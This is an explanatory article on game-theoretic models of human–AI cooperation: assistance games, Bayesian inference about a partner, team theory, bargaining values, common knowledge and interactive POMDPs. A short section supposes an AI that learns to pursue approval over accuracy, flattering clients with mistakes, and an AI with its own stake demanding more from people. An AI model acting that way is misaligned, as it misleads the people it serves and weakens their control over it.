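# Recursive cooperative games between a human and an AI

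## What the models describe, and the concepts they use

Recursive cooperative games between a human and an AI are mathematical models of joint decisions. The person and the AI act towards a result that both have a stake in, and each chooses its actions partly by working out what the other believes, wants and will do next. The name covers a family of models that economists, roboticists and computer scientists built for different purposes and with different basic assumptions, such as whether the two players want exactly the same thing.

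Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, paired a person with an AI in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build structures out of cubic blocks. Both could place and break blocks, but only the person saw the plan of the house they were to build. The pair gained a point for every correct move and lost one for every wrong move, so neither could do well at the other's expense. The AI had practised on other houses, but there were on the order of 10^400 possible designs, and it had to infer this one from what the person did. At one point the AI built the walls too tall. The person broke one of the surplus blocks, and the AI then broke the others.

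Breaking that block earned only one point directly, but it was worth much more because the AI took it as evidence about the height of the whole wall. A person who expects the AI to make that inference can break one block and move on, while a person who doesn't should clear the whole layer herself. The AI should therefore interpret a single broken block differently depending on which of these people it is working with. Each player's best move depends on how the other will interpret it.

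Every model in the family has two players, the actions open to each, payoffs that depend on what both do, information that only one player has, and beliefs about the other player. In the Minecraft game, only the person has private information. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), both players have some. A person and an AI with a robot arm assemble nine coloured pieces on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Each has a flat picture of the finished structure from its own side and cannot see the other's picture, and neither picture alone is enough to determine the structure.

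### "Cooperative" and "recursive"

Both adjectives in the name have a second meaning in game theory, and the second meanings cause confusion.

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements, though their interests may conflict. For example, two firms that could save money by sharing a warehouse can sign a contract that a court will enforce. The theory is about which agreements such players will reach and how they will split the saving. Most of the human–AI models are cooperative in a different sense. They are common-payoff games, in which both players receive the same payoff from every outcome. Neither can gain by letting the other down, so they do not need binding agreements, but they can still do badly if they know different things or fail to settle on the same plan. Bargaining models, in which the human and the AI (or whoever the AI acts for) have different stakes,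 belong to the older tradition of binding agreements.

"Recursive" here refers to reasoning about reasoning. The AI forms a belief about the person, whose behaviour depends on her belief about the AI, and so on. In 1957, Hugh Everett used the term "recursive games" for something else, a set of smaller contests between two opponents. Each round either ends play with a payoff or sends the players to another contest in the set, or back to the same one. The recursion is in the sequence of contests, and the players don't need to have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

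### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule for what a player does given what that player has observed. "Break any block above the third layer" is a policy for someone who has seen the plan. The AI has not seen the plan, so it cannot follow that policy, but it can follow "if the person breaks a block, break the others in that layer". A best response is the policy that does best given the other player's policy.

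Suppose the person and the AI must bridge a gap, working from opposite ends without seeing each other. Each can build half of an arch or half of a beam. An arch is better than a beam, but mismatched halves are useless. Each cell of the payoff table shows the payoff that both players receive for that pair of choices.

| | AI starts an arch | AI starts a beam |
|---|---|---|
| **Person starts an arch** | 10 | 0 |
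| **Person starts a beam** | 0 | 4 |

If either the person or the AI starts a beam, the other's best response is to start a beam too. Two beams are therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Two arches are another equilibrium, and also the optimal joint policy, meaning the pair of policies with the highest expected shared payoff. A third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with particular probabilities, yields only about 2.9 on average. A pair that has settled on beams earns 4 instead of 10, and neither player can fix this alone, because the payoff drops to zero if only one of them switches.

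Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that the person will start an arch. Starting an arch then yields 10p on average and starting a beam yields 4(1 − p), so the AI should start an arch whenever p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. But the person is making the same calculation about the AI, so her choice depends on her estimate of the AI's choice, which depends on its estimate of hers. Nothing in the table stops this regress, even though the players have no conflict of interest.

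When two joint policies are equally good, the players still have to choose the same one. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants either a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button, after which the AI picks up an object. They always succeed if both players treat each button as standing for the object of the same colour, or if both treat it as standing for the object of the other colour. These are the only two of the 16 joint policies (four ways to assign buttons to wishes, four ways to assign objects to buttons) that always succeed, but some of the other 14 are also equilibria. Suppose both wishes are equally likely, the person always presses blue and the AI always picks up the red object. They succeed half the time, and neither can improve on that by changing policy alone.

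In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the core difficulty is that the players start without a common language and each human action must both earn reward and inform the AI. The most informative action may therefore not be the one that earns the most reward.

For the construction task, Mangalindan and colleagues trained two simulated builders by holding one fixed while the other improved against it, then swapping them, a method close to the definition of a best response. The trained pair finished all ten test runs, in five steps on average. When one of the two was paired with a planner based on a language model instead, they finished none. The planner may be part of the reason, since two copies of it finished only six runs in ten. But people also did badly with the trained builder: four of five participants gave up in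 frustration, although all five completed the task with the language-model planners. The samples are very small, but the results are what one would expect if the builders had learned policies that work only with each other.

### Learning from what the other player does

Bayes' rule says how a belief should change with evidence. For a design and an observed action it reads

P(design | action) = P(action | design) × P(design) / P(action),

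where P(action) is the sum of P(action | design) × P(design) over all the candidate designs. P(design) is the prior, the probability before the observation. The demanding term is P(action | design), the chance that a person with that design in mind would have acted as she did. To fill it in, the AI needs a theory of how people choose.

The usual theory is noisy rationality: people choose better actions with higher probability, but not always the best one. The standard version is the softmax (or Boltzmann) formula, which Fisac and colleagues take from psychology and econometrics as a case of a choice rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959:

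P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(b)).

U(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the rationality parameter. The person picks at random when β = 0, and the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

In the wall example, the plan is equally likely to call for three layers or four. The AI has laid a fourth layer, and the person breaks a block in it. Breaking the block has a value of 1 under the three-layer plan and -1 under the four-layer plan, while leaving it alone has a value of 0. With β = 1, the formula gives the person a 73% chance of breaking the block under the three-layer plan and a 27% chance under the four-layer plan, so by Bayes' rule the AI should now be 73% confident in three layers. A second broken block raises this to 88%. With β = 3, the first broken block alone raises it to 95%. How strongly the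 same action counts as evidence therefore depends on how reliable the AI takes the person to be, and an AI that sets β too high will mistake an accidental break for an instruction.

The softmax formula described real people poorly in the one direct test here. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated builder to approximate softmax choice and compared it with recordings of human players. It predicted their moves far worse than a model that imitated the recordings (a cross entropy of 12.2 against 1.9, where lower is better). It also built much too quickly, finishing 96% of a house in five minutes, against 42% for people. The model they chose, which combines imitation with planning ahead, reached 44%. The test is narrow, since the recordings came from five players and the builder only approximated the formula, in a game with over 20,000 possible actions. The softmax rule may work well for a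 choice between two buttons. It is popular at least as much for its convenience as for its accuracy, since a single number turns any table of payoffs into the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

The standard model for acting well on such beliefs is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. One agent acts over time in a world whose state it cannot fully see. After each action, the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward and a partial or noisy observation. A policy maps the agent's observations so far, or the belief it has formed from them, to its next action. In the Minecraft game, the hidden part of the state is the house plan, and the person's moves are the AI's observations. If the AI is 73% confident that the plan has three layers, removing another block from the fourth gains 0.46 points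 on average (0.73 − 0.27). The AI can remove the block now, or do something else while it waits for better evidence.

The game becomes a POMDP for the AI only after someone fixes the human's policy, which makes her part of the environment, responding by a known rule. If she changes her behaviour because of what she thinks the AI believes, and the rule leaves this out, the AI will mispredict her. Mangalindan and colleagues instead start from a decentralised POMDP, which has several decision-makers, each with its own information, and one shared reward. In practice, only small problems of this type can be solved exactly.

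### What the players know about each other's knowledge

Many of the models depend on a common prior, a probability distribution that both players start from and know they share. Each player can use it to work out what the other now believes. If the person knows that the AI initially gave three layers a probability of 50%, and knows what β it uses, she can calculate that her one broken block has raised that probability to 73%. If she wrongly thinks the AI started at 10%, she will calculate 23% and keep breaking blocks to convey what the AI has already understood.

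Common knowledge is stronger than shared knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the manufacturer of the two-button machine programs the AI to fetch the blue object when the blue button is pressed, and the person reads this code in the manual. Both players now know the code, but she may hesitate if she is unsure whether her machine has the latest program, and the AI may doubt what her press means if it is unsure whether she has read the manual. If the AI explains the code aloud and she confirms it, most of this doubt goes away.

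A real person and AI seldom have a common prior in the strict sense, and nobody can check an endless series of statements about who knows what. Modellers make these assumptions because the mathematics is much harder without them.

### Team theory

Economists developed the analysis of common payoffs under divided information in the 1950s to study organisations, before research on AI assistants began. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) starts a scientific treatment of organisation problems with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". Marschak's collaborator Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory between the study of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

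Arrow (1982) states the general problem in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. Some quantities are unknown, but every team member knows their probability distribution. Each member learns something about the quantities and makes a decision based only on that. The problem is to choose every member's decision rule in advance so that the rules together give the best expected result.

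Arrow's example shows how much is lost when information is divided. Each of several managers holds a resource, and only that manager knows how much of it there is. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution and any excess is wasted. Whatever a manager keeps back earns a smaller, fixed return per unit elsewhere. Arrow proves that each manager should contribute everything up to a cap, which is the same for all managers, and keep the rest. Suppose two managers have independent holdings, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a unit kept back is worth 0.25. Arrow's formula then gives a cap of 0.5. The expected total is about 0.354, compared with 0.417 if each manager could see the other's holding.

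Arrow also notes that in an optimal set of rules, each manager's rule must be the best response to the others' rules. His example can be used to show that rules meeting this condition are not always optimal. With the numbers above, any common cap between 0 and 0.75 is an equilibrium, because anything a manager contributes beyond the other's maximum is wasted. At a cap of zero, both managers keep everything and the total falls to 0.25. As in the two-beam example, neither can improve the result by changing their rule alone. Radner had shown in 1962 that this problem does not arise in a class of team problems with smooth and strictly convex costs, but his result does not apply here because Arrow's production rule has a kink where the two contributions are equal.

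Team theory assumes that somebody picks the rules for every member before work begins. Each member then carries out its part, so there is no regress of beliefs about beliefs. Fisac and colleagues make the corresponding point about games in which only the human knows the payoff function. If both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly beforehand, an ordinary POMDP yields an optimal pair of policies. In practice, an engineer can install a policy in the AI but not in the human, so the AI has to reason about what she will do and what she expects of it.

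### The questions the models answer

A model of this family needs payoffs, starting beliefs and assumptions about how the human behaves. Under those assumptions, researchers can use it to work out what the AI should conclude from a broken block, whether the AI should act on that conclusion now or wait, and when the person should take a less productive action because the AI will learn from it. They also use the models to study how many levels of "she thinks that I think" reasoning are worth the effort, how much computation a good joint policy takes, and how much the pair loses when the AI's assumptions about the human are wrong. When the human and the AI have different stakes, another question is how they divide the gain.

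## Dividing the gain when the two have different stakes

Suppose a translator works with an AI that a software company runs. Alone, the translator would earn $400 from a job. The company alone would earn $100 by selling the client the unedited machine translation. If she edits the AI's draft, the client will pay $1,000. Working together therefore earns them $500 more than working separately, and they have to decide how to divide it.

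Cooperative game theory describes this situation by what each player can get alone and what the two can get together: v(H) = 4 for the human translator, v(A) = 1 for the company on the AI's side, and v(HA) = 10 for the pair. The core is the set of splits that give neither player a reason to leave. Here it contains every split of 10 that gives the translator at least 4 and the company at least 1, so she could get anything from 4 to 9, and the core does not determine which.

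The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, chooses one split by averaging what each player adds. If the translator comes first, she brings 4. If she joins the company, she raises the total from 1 to 10 and so adds 9. Her average is 6.5. The company adds 1 or 6, for an average of 3.5. With two players, this amounts to giving each what they could earn alone plus half the gain:

φ(H) = v(H) + ½[v(HA) − v(H) − v(A)].

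According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this averaging rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. For example, relabelling the players must not change what each role receives, and a player's share in two combined games must equal the sum of their shares in each game.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets conditions that an agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both players, a symmetrical situation should give a symmetrical result, and removing deals that the players would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. Nash proved that the agreement must then maximise the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the translator receives x, the product is (x − 4)(9 − x). It equals 4 at x = 5 and x = 8, and peaks at 6.25 when x = 6.5. Nash's solution is therefore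 also 6.5 and 3.5. The two rules agree because money can change hands and each side values every dollar equally, so Nash's rule gives both players the same profit.

### Threats and the coco value

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither player can affect the other without the other's consent. This assumption often fails when a human and an AI already share files or equipment. Suppose the translator and the company must each choose whether to set up for the company's online editor or for her own software. The second column below lists the payoffs, with hers first.

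| Translator's choice, company's choice | Payoffs | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, editor | 6, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Editor, software | 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Software, editor | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Software, software | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns show the decomposition in Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. The common part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and both players want it to be large. The opposed part is half the difference, the translator's payoff minus the company's, which the translator wants to raise and the company wants to lower. The translator's payoff is the common part plus the opposed part, and the company's is the common part minus the opposed part.

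The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, comes from solving each part separately. The best common result, the team optimum, is 5 for each player. In the opposed part, the translator can guarantee herself 0.5 by choosing her software, and the company can hold her to 0.5 by choosing it too. Her coco value is therefore 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the company's is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. To reach these values, both use the editor, which gives her 6 and the company 4, and she pays the company 0.5.

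Neither player would want to move away from 6 and 4, but she still pays because of what would happen if the talks failed. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to bargainers who first declare what they will do in that event. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that only the difference between the two fallback payoffs then matters, because the players share everything above them equally. Here both would fall back on the software and earn 4 and 3. Using the editor adds 3 to the total, so each gets 1.5 more, which brings them to 5.5 and 4.5.

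The division also depends on how much a player would lose by carrying out a threat. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, a player can cooperate or walk away. If she cooperates, she gets 1 and the other player gets 5, or she gets 2 and the other gets 4, depending on the other's choice. If she walks away, both get nothing. The solution gives each player 3. If she can lose 1 by walking away, the solution gives her 2.5 and the other player 3.5. A Shapley value calculated from what each can guarantee alone doesn't reflect this change, because it gives her 3.5 and the other player 2.5 in both versions.

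Because the coco value is sensitive to threats, it is more plausible as a forecast of bargaining than as a rule for treating people fairly. It would give a larger share to a company whose AI could wreck the translator's files without any loss to the company. Kohlberg and Neyman apply their method to an official who can sell building permits. Kalai and Kalai defend the principle that a player should never gain by losing an option. Otherwise, they argue, two neighbours who share a lawn would each have a reason to break their own sprinkler first, so that the other had to water it. But they accept that if one neighbour owned the lawn, it might seem unfair for her to demand payment for watering it. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the payoffs alone don't determine who is entitled to what.

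### What private information changes

Knowledge can change both the total and the shares. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers, who earn $1 and $2 per hot dog and each choose between an airport and a beach. The airport has 40 customers. The beach has 200 if the day is sunny and none if it is cloudy, which are equally likely. With no forecast, the sellers' coco values are 95 and 145. They become 115 and 145 if only the first seller knows the weather, and 85 and 175 if only the second does. The total rises by 20 either way, but when only the second seller knows, the first is worse off than when neither did.

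These figures assume that the players honestly share what they know. Suppose a job costs the company 4, and the translator values it at either 10 or 6, which only she knows. An equal split of the gain means a price of 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. If she values the job at 10, she can claim to value it at 6 and keep 5 instead of 3. A fixed price of 5 removes the reason to lie, but the company then gets only 1 of the total gain of 6 when she values the job at 10. The problem can be worse when both sides have private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, in general, no procedure can then guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through.

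Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's solution using incentive-compatible mechanisms, which are procedures that give no player a reason to misreport. Salamanca (2018) points out in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* that the coco value doesn't have this restriction. Salamanca also proves that the coco value gives the same expected shares as a related solution of Myerson's that allows for threats, if the players can verify each other's private information when they carry out the agreement.

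Kalai and Kalai's procedure for players who already hold private information requires payoffs to become observable afterwards. It can handle payoffs that depend on the weather or a market price, but not how much someone enjoys owning a work of art, which they give as an example of a case outside the theory. What a person wants from an AI is often similarly hard to observe, so the procedure leaves out much of what matters in a human–AI pair.

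### Does the AI have a stake?

A company has a stake in the deal because it has costs and revenues. People disagree about whether the AI itself belongs in the payoff table.

On the assistance-game view, the AI has no separate stake. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define a game in which the AI's payoff is exactly the human's, although at first only the human knows what that payoff is. The AI aims to satisfy her desires without adopting them. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, its objective is that she gets coffee, not that it gets some too. They contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party, such as an employer, sets incentives for another, such as an employee, whose own interests differ. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from a gap in information, because designers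 who could write down the correct payoff function could program it in.

The argument is strong for an AI that plans from a payoff function written in its code, but weaker for one trained until its actions score well, because several aims can produce the same scores. An AI that trains only on jobs where clients approve of accurate translations might learn to pursue accuracy or approval, and the difference would show only when a client prefers a flattering mistake. Writing down the correct payoff function would not reveal which aim the AI had learned. An AI has an acquired stake in this sense if it consistently chooses as if some outcomes were worth more to it than others, and anyone who wants to predict its choices has to put those values in the table. Such a stake does not require consciousness or imply that anyone owes the AI anything.

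The principal–agent view fits the provider whatever the AI has learned. Suppose the company can run a careful model, which costs it 2 and produces a draft worth 8 to the translator, or a quick one, which costs 0.5 and produces a draft worth 5. At a flat fee of 3, the company earns 1 from the careful model and 2.5 from the quick one, so it runs the quick one and she gains 2. If she offers 4.75 for a careful draft, the company earns 2.75 and she gains 3.25. Both do better, provided she can tell which draft she has received. The problem remains even if the AI has no stake of its own, because it could serve the company's interests perfectly and still serve the translator badly. If the company earns more the longer people use its product, it may even profit from an AI that changes their habits.

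Contractualist proposals treat alignment as agreement on terms that parties with different interests could all accept. In the more modest version, the parties are users, providers and other people the AI affects. The AI carries out the terms but is not a party to them. One argument for this approach is that people disagree, so there may be no single human payoff function for an AI to learn. Another is that it is easier to check whether an AI has kept to a stated term than whether it has the right values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension of their model in which the AI serves several people with competing objectives. Deciding how much each person's objectives count would again raise the problem of how to divide the gain.

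A more ambitious version makes the AI a party to the bargain too. An AI with an acquired stake might have more reason to cooperate if it gained something by doing so. But in bargaining theory the terms depend on what each side could do without a deal, so a more capable AI could demand more. People would also be negotiating over an aim they may have created by accident and might prefer to train away. The proposal is worth considering mainly where retraining has failed or where nobody can tell whether it has worked.

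### Binding agreements, side payments and comparable payoffs

In Kalai and Kalai's smallest example, one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. If the other player can make an enforceable promise to pay her 2, both end up 1 ahead. Without such a promise, she has no reason to make the sacrifice. The translator can hold a company to such a promise in court. She has no comparable remedy against an AI, though its developer may be able to restrict what it does. Promises to an AI are no easier to enforce, since whoever made the promise could retrain the AI or switch it off.

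Side payments matter because the largest total often comes from an outcome that favours one player. A shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), gives another example with two hot-dog sellers, who make profits of $3 and $1 per customer. Their total is largest when the more profitable seller goes to the beach, for payoffs of 600 and 80. With side payments, they can do this every day and settle on 440 and 240. Without them, Nash's solution has the sellers toss a coin for the beach, for average payoffs of 420 and 140. Both earn less, and the total falls from 680 to 560. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) likewise gives a game whose coco value the players cannot reach without side payments.

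A company can receive money, but an AI with its own stake may have no use for it. The human would have to offer something the AI's behaviour showed that it valued, perhaps computing time, and there is no reason to expect this to transfer one for one as dollars do.

The coco value also requires both payoffs to be in the same unit. Suppose the AI's side of the editor table showed the AI's own reward instead of the company's income, and engineers doubled every reward. The AI's best policies would stay the same, because doubling all rewards does not change their order, but the translator's coco value would rise from 5.5 to 6 and her payment would disappear. Nash's product rule avoids this problem, because doubling one player's gains doubles the product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the largest product. But using the rule still requires knowing what the AI would get without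 a deal and how much the AI values one outcome relative to another.

The three assumptions are often reasonable for a human and a provider, at least where a contract can specify the work and both sides can check it. But all of them are doubtful when a human works with an AI that has a stake of its own.

### When the payoffs coincide

Where the assumptions do hold, the players can settle the division first and then work as a team. Kalai and Kalai describe a partnership in which the players fix a transfer in advance and split their total earnings equally, so that each can then gain only by raising the total. The translator and the company could each take half of the client's payment, and the company could pay her a further 1.5 from its half. If the client pays 10, she receives 6.5 and the company 3.5. If better work brings in 12, they receive 7.5 and 4.5.

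In a common-payoff game, the opposed part is zero in every cell, so the coco value is the highest payoff in the table, which is 10 for each player in the bridge example.

But the formula assumes that the players find the best cell. The pair that has settled on beams still earns 4, and dividing that fairly won't increase it. Kalai and Kalai mention the same difficulty and suggest ruling out the worse equilibrium as one that cooperative players would not choose, but this assumes the coordination that the pair lacks. The AI may also lack information about the person's preferences, even though neither player has a reason to lie when their payoffs coincide. A person who is willing to tell the AI everything may still be unable to put all her preferences into words, so the AI has to learn the rest from what she does.

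## Beliefs about beliefs, and where the chain stops

In the wall example, only the person knows how many layers the plan calls for. That private fact is enough to produce an endless chain of beliefs. Suppose that three and four layers are equally likely, that there is a 40% chance the AI has glimpsed the plan on the person's screen, and that, if it has, there is a 50% chance she noticed.

The chain begins with the AI's belief about the plan. The AI is certain if it glimpsed the plan and split 50–50 otherwise. The person's best move depends on which it is, so she needs a belief about the AI's belief. If she noticed the glimpse, she is certain that the AI knows. If she noticed nothing, Bayes' rule gives a 25% chance that it knows (0.2 out of 0.8).

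The AI has to predict whether the human will explain the plan, so it needs a belief about her belief. If it glimpsed the plan, there is a 50% chance that she is certain it knows the plan and a 50% chance that she thinks it is only 25% likely to know. If it glimpsed nothing, she had nothing to notice, so the AI can be sure that she thinks it is 25% likely to know. She cannot tell which of these beliefs the AI holds about her, so she needs a belief about that too, and so on without end.

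These beliefs affect what the players do. Suppose explaining the plan loses 1 point, and an AI that has not seen the plan guesses, losing 4 points if it is wrong. If she noticed nothing, staying silent loses 1.5 points on average (0.75 × 0.5 × 4), so she should explain. If she noticed the glimpse, she should stay silent and save the point. An AI that has seen nothing can therefore expect an explanation and should wait for it.

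### Packing the chain into types

In 1967, John Harsanyi proposed replacing the chain with types. A player's type contains all the private information that matters to that player's decision, including beliefs about the other player's type. Here the AI has three types, depending on whether it saw a three-layer plan, a four-layer plan, or nothing. The person has four, because she has one of two plans and either noticed a glimpse or did not.

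Each type has a list of probabilities for the other player's types. For example, a person with a three-layer plan who noticed nothing assigns a 25% probability to "the AI saw three layers" and 75% to "the AI saw nothing". Anyone who has all seven lists can work out any belief in the chain by looking up one list after another.

Harsanyi's method starts from a given set of types and doesn't establish whether any set is large enough to include every possible chain. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that such a set exists under quite general conditions. In their construction, the first layer of a chain is a player's probabilities for the facts of the world. The second layer gives probabilities for combinations of those facts and the other player's first layer, and each later layer adds the other player's next one. The layers must be coherent, meaning that each agrees with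 the layers below it about everything they both cover. A complete coherent chain is then equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other player's complete chain. This justifies defining a type as a belief about the facts and the other player's type, although the definition looks circular.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) point out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models of a player, so many types match no computer program.

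In the example, all seven lists come from one common prior: 50% for each plan, 40% for a glimpse, and 50% for noticing it. Types do not require a common prior. The person could believe that the AI almost never looks at her screen, while the AI puts the chance of a glimpse at 40%. With a common prior, the players' beliefs differ only because they have seen different things, and every pair of policies has a single expected payoff. Without one, the person and the AI could disagree about which joint policy is best, even though they receive the same payoff from every outcome.

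### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a case in which even a long chain of "she knows that it knows" is not as good as common knowledge. Suppose the person and the AI each prepare parts for design A or design B. A is the right design on ordinary days, which are 60% of all days, and B is right on the others. The table below shows the payoffs, with the person's first, using the values of 2 and −4 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for this game.

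| Person's choice, AI's choice | Ordinary day | Changed day |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B, A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the person learns what kind of day it is. On a changed day, her computer automatically emails the AI. The AI's server confirms, her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message goes missing. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the two sides together send an average of 100 messages on a changed day. Each player knows only how many messages its own side has sent.

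Suppose the person chooses A on ordinary days. An AI that has received nothing is 99.3% sure that the day is ordinary, so it chooses A too. Now suppose the day has changed and the person's computer has sent one message without receiving a confirmation. Either the message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.3%, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. If the message was lost, the AI chooses A. Choosing B would therefore give the person at most 2 × 0.497 − 4 × 0.503, or about −1, while A cannot give her less than 0, so she chooses A.

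An AI that has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back is in the same position. There is a 50.3% chance that the person never got the confirmation, in which case she chooses A, so the AI does too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. In the only equilibrium in which the person chooses A on ordinary days, both players always choose A. If the change were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium worth 2 to each. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later analysis of the same game, the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

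In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) checks whether a fact is common knowledge by moving from the true situation to any that one player cannot rule out, then to any that the other player could not rule out there, and so on. The fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation these steps can reach. In the email game, they lead from a thousand confirmations back to an ordinary day, so even that many confirmations don't make it common knowledge that the day is not ordinary.

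Liang also describes a looser standard from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when both players give it a probability of at least p, both give at least p to the claim that both do so, and so on. In the email game, the change never becomes common p-belief for any p above 49.7%. Whatever number of messages the players treat as enough, a player who has just reached that number is 49.7% sure that the other has too. But B is worth choosing only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose it.

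That two-thirds threshold depends on who bears the loss. In Rubinstein's game, only the player who chose B loses anything in a mismatch. If both players lost 4, as they would in a common-payoff game, B would be the better choice whenever the other player was more than 40% likely to choose it, because choosing A could also lead to a loss. It would then be an equilibrium for both players to choose B as soon as they know about the change. This would yield 1.98 on average, compared with 1.2 for always choosing A.

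So in the email game, a person and an AI with the same payoffs may still coordinate over an unreliable channel, but not with certainty. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* states Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses's 1990 theorem that if a system guarantees that two generals attack together, the attack must be common knowledge whenever it happens. Players who can tolerate an occasional mismatch need less than common knowledge.

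### How people treat a broken chain

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested whether people notice the difference between a few layers of knowledge and common knowledge. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they can meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Each player also states how certain they are that the colleague will make the same choice. Players recruited online started with a bonus of $10. At the highest level of certainty, a round cost a player 1 cent if they met in the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they made different choices.

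A player who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for coffee. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and not know that both do. Each earlier arrival time adds a layer of knowledge but never produces common knowledge. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to their offices, which would leave each with $9.80 after ten rounds.

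The 680 online players kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of their 340 pairs had any bonus left after ten rounds. Another 122 players, all university students, did slightly better. Across all three groups, about 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When one player in a pair had arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs made different choices. Players did not adopt the safe policy as they gained experience.

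Afterwards, fewer than 4% correctly answered that no arrival time makes the canteen safe. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few layers of shared knowledge for common knowledge.

These answers are better evidence for that conclusion than the choices are, because going to the canteen at 8:20 makes sense if nearly everyone else does, whatever one thinks of the logic. Some participants, though, probably understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. An AI that followed the chain to its end and always went to the office would fail to meet almost every colleague who arrived early. To work well with these players, it would need a model of how they choose.

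### Interactive POMDPs

In an ordinary POMDP, the AI can represent the person only as part of the environment, for example as noise that sometimes changes the state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, includes her in the hidden state, which becomes an interactive state (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of the other player. The model may be a simple rule, such as choosing every action equally often. It may also be a type in Harsanyi's sense, which specifies the player's beliefs, abilities and payoffs and assumes she acts optimally given these. Like a POMDP, an I-POMDP also has transition probabilities, observation probabilities and a reward, but these can depend on both players' actions.

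Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither player can see or directly alter the other's model. The AI can change what the person believes only by doing something she can observe.

When the AI takes an action and receives an observation o, it updates its belief b to b′:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) P(h | m) T(s′ | s, a, h) O(o | s′, a, h) P(m′ | m, a, h, s′).

Here a is the AI's action, h is the person's, and the sum runs over s, m and h. P(h | m) is the probability that a person with model m would do h. T is the probability that the state becomes s′, and O is the probability of the AI's observation. The last factor is the probability that the person's model becomes m′, which the AI calculates by working out what she might observe and how she would update her beliefs.

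To find P(h | m), the AI must solve the person's decision problem, which may itself contain a model of the AI. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep this nesting finite by starting at level 0. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other player as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 player also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other player. A level-2 player's beliefs can include level-1 models, and so on.

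Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's worked example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is -100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and -1 for listening. A player who listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, and may hear a creak if the other player opens a door. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so earlier growls are no longer evidence of where it is. They show a belief update at level 1, and the same numbers can illustrate level 2.

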